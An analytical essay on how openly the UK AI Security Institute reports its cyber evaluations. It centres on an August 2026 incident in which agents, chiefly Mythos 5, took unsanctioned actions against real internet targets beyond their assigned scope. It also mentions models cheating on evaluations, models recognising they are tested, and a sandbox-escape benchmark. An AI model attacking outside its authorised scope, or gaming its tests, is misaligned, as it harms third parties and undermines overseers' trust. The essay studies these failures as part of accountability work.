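In its first technical post, in May 2024, AISI (2024) gave results for five models without naming them. Its hacking puzzles came from two public competitions, picoCTF and CSAW. The best models solved more than half of the picoCTF puzzles, which the organisers write for high-school students. Readers could look up the competitions' puzzles but not tell which company's model had solved them.

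The position has since roughly reversed. The institute now names the models, but its main scores come from its own tests. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and results for OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, far more than the handful in its public results. They said it could not release everything because the results "often contain sensitive material".

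In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government has since given transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing the December 2025 trends report. A year later the institute released a technical report on Zero Energy on the same day as the results. That report openly described the range's faults, and outside writers drew much of their criticism from it.

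### What a reader can check

The April 2026 post on Mythos Preview is a fair example of the shorter format. It gives the success rates, the token budgets and the number of runs behind each average. For instance, with the full 100 million tokens, AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each on The Last Ones, and four older models five times each. A chart shows how far the best and worst runs got.

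The post contains no tasks, prompts or transcripts (the full record of what a model did). It refers readers to a separate paper for a description of The Last Ones, but it does not explain how staff decided that a model had completed a step. It also has no run-by-run table. Published accounts disagree on how often GPT-5.5 finished the range, and a table of its runs would have settled the question.

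The institute has published mostly tools. In 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and later that year it released dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. It has since added parts of its wider research software and SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the isolated environment they run in. An outsider could use these to rebuild much of the institute's testing setup, but would still need a network for the model to attack.

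### The case for more detail

Researchers at Fudan University in China have built an open alternative, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can download its hacking tests and the software to run them and check the results. It has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some of the networks have defences that The Last Ones lacks, including decoy machines and a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour.

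Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, rising to 33.0% and 46.3% with more concrete hints. These scores look modest for a model that had finished The Last Ones. The two tests differ in many ways, though, and outsiders can investigate which differences matter. For example, Liu and colleagues capped the number of steps each system could take, and anyone who thinks the cap was too tight can raise it and rerun the tests. An outsider with the same doubt about The Last Ones, which Liu and colleagues list as not open source, has to ask the institute.

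More detail would also help readers find faulty tests. The institute has itself disclosed that it found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, that it misconfigured the router on Zero Energy, and that it gave some agents on another range faulty instructions. Nobody could have worked this out from a success rate. The disclosures count in the institute's favour, but they cover only the faults its staff noticed.

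Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so most companies cannot test it on their own systems. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions objects that security teams must therefore rely on second-hand reports to decide whether they need to rethink the threats they face.

The manager of the dental-supply firm couldn't tell what to fix from reading that a model completed 22 of 32 steps on average. If the institute added that the model usually reached the file server with a password someone had left in a script, the manager could start looking for such passwords right away. Defenders mainly need to know which kinds of weakness the model used and which protections stopped it, and the institute could tell them that without releasing the range.

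### Reasons to hold back

The institute explained much of its caution in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Its staff handle commercial secrets about unreleased models, as well as information on how to misuse models and remove their safeguards. They use code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-deployment test. The institute also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it tries not to reveal its full methodology even to them.

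Keeping tasks private protects the test. If the institute published the route through The Last Ones, it could end up in the training data of later models, which might then follow it from memory. Until the summer of 2026 the institute also normally gave models open internet access during cyber tests, so a model could have looked up a published solution. Detailed descriptions might also help a model recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform, had worked out the institute's name.

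This argument is strong for new tasks but weaker for old ones. Even the longest puzzles in the institute's suite have become too easy to rank the best models. The institute still uses the suite to compare weaker models, so publishing the old puzzles would do some harm, but less than publishing Zero Energy.

Details of an attack can also help criminals. The danger is small when the weakness exists only in a made-up network, but much greater when a model breaks software that real companies use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AI systems looking for other flaws found a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program. Publishing a full transcript before the flaw was fixed would have shown attackers how to exploit it. Irregular has left details of unpatched flaws out of its published findings. This risk justifies delaying publication but doesn't justify permanent secrecy. Security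 researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker, allow time for a fix and then publish.

The institute also has to keep developers willing to cooperate, because access is voluntary. Commercial testers are under similar pressure. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it timed its report on a faulty test environment to follow public comments from all the customers concerned. A developer could reasonably object if the institute revealed how an unreleased model works, but would have little reason to object to individual scores when the institute has already published their average.

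The table applies these four reasons to each kind of detail.

| Detail | Reasons to withhold it | What the institute could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Leaks into training data, sometimes help to attackers | Old tasks, or a worked example at each level |
| Prompts | Clues to the task, or tricks for getting round safeguards | The wording, with sensitive parts removed |
| Transcripts | All four reasons | Edited extracts, and the rest after any fixes |
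| Rules for scoring steps | Clues to the route | A general description |
| Run-by-run results | None of the four | The full table |
| Model version and test dates | Developers' confidences | Both, once the model is public |

Run-by-run results are the clearest omission. With them, readers could calculate the uncertainty and see whether a few good runs had pulled up an average.

### The August 2026 incident

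The institute published much more than usual in August 2026, when it had to explain a failure of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. Staff found that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations over the internet. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute published its account a week later, after notifying GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved. It attached a technical report that Out-Law, a legal news service, puts at 35 pages.

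The institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Readers can compare the two models that took unsanctioned actions because the institute gave the number of runs for each. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them. These rates are not estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off safeguards and allowed open internet access. The runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left online.

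Many critics thought the set-up was careless. In a post on 5 August, Willison (2026) was most surprised that the institute had put no restrictions on the agents' network access. Because the safeguards were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Other critics said the danger should have been obvious after a similar incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, as reported in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*.

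The institute largely conceded the point. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and because they needed to download tools. That is a good reason to let agents download software, but not to let them contact strangers.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, was more forgiving. He told Inside AI Policy that the institute had drawn good lessons and that he was more critical of the AI companies than of independent evaluators. He also thought refusing to test would be worse, because criminals will use the models whether or not anyone has tested them.

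### Whether the models went "rogue"

Another complaint was that "rogue" was the wrong word for models that had been trying to do what the testers asked. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* similarly argued that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, but that testers can easily set them up to attack. The institute itself used the word "unsanctioned". Schneier (2026) used "rogue" in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* but compared the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not intend.

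The institute had published its prompts, so readers could argue about this from the evidence. Schneier noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not given the exact prompts for their own incidents. In one prompt, the institute told the agent it was conducting a penetration test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses) against three connected environments, and should compromise all three and retrieve the flag. In another, it allowed the agent to install software packages. A reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed to an instruction that agents should not give up if their first approach failed.

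The institute acknowledged that it had never told the agents what they must not do on the internet. It had thought this unnecessary, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow written principles of behaviour. Schneier concluded that the agents had gone "beyond the scope of the assignment" without breaking any explicit prohibition. This seems right, because a human tester with the same instructions would understand that a list of three targets excludes everyone else, even though the prompt did not include that rule.

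The institute also disclosed that some prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. But it reported unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the correct instructions too, so critics could not blame the whole incident on the faulty prompts.

Some commentators went further and suspected that the frightening results were a publicity stunt, meant to advertise the models' power or to help the big developers win regulation that would stifle open-source rivals. Schneier dismissed the idea of a conspiracy, saying it made no sense for companies to set their own models up to fail a test of their behaviour. That doesn't fully answer the charge, since a model that behaves badly may still look capable, and Schneier himself thought OpenAI had tried to turn its own incident into good publicity. But the charge is weak against the institute,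 which blamed its own decisions in its report, and none of the critics' published arguments included evidence that it had staged anything.

### What changed afterwards

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most of its evaluation work. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. A model with restricted internet access may score lower than it would have under the old rules, so the institute should state the restrictions alongside each future score.

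The prompts could not show whether the agents knew their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the institute by recreating the test in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

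These results weaken the genie comparison. Schneier attributed the behaviour largely to the models' poor grasp of context, but Mythos 5 could often describe the harm correctly and attacked anyway. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain all of the attacks, though clearer prompts might still have prevented some of them.

Anthropic published a parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. By then it had resumed outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The institute had published its prompts and a detailed account of an Anthropic model misbehaving, and Anthropic still worked with it on the follow-up less than three months later. But Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from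 the institute four weeks after the incident report came out, so the episode does not prove that publishing this much has no drawbacks.
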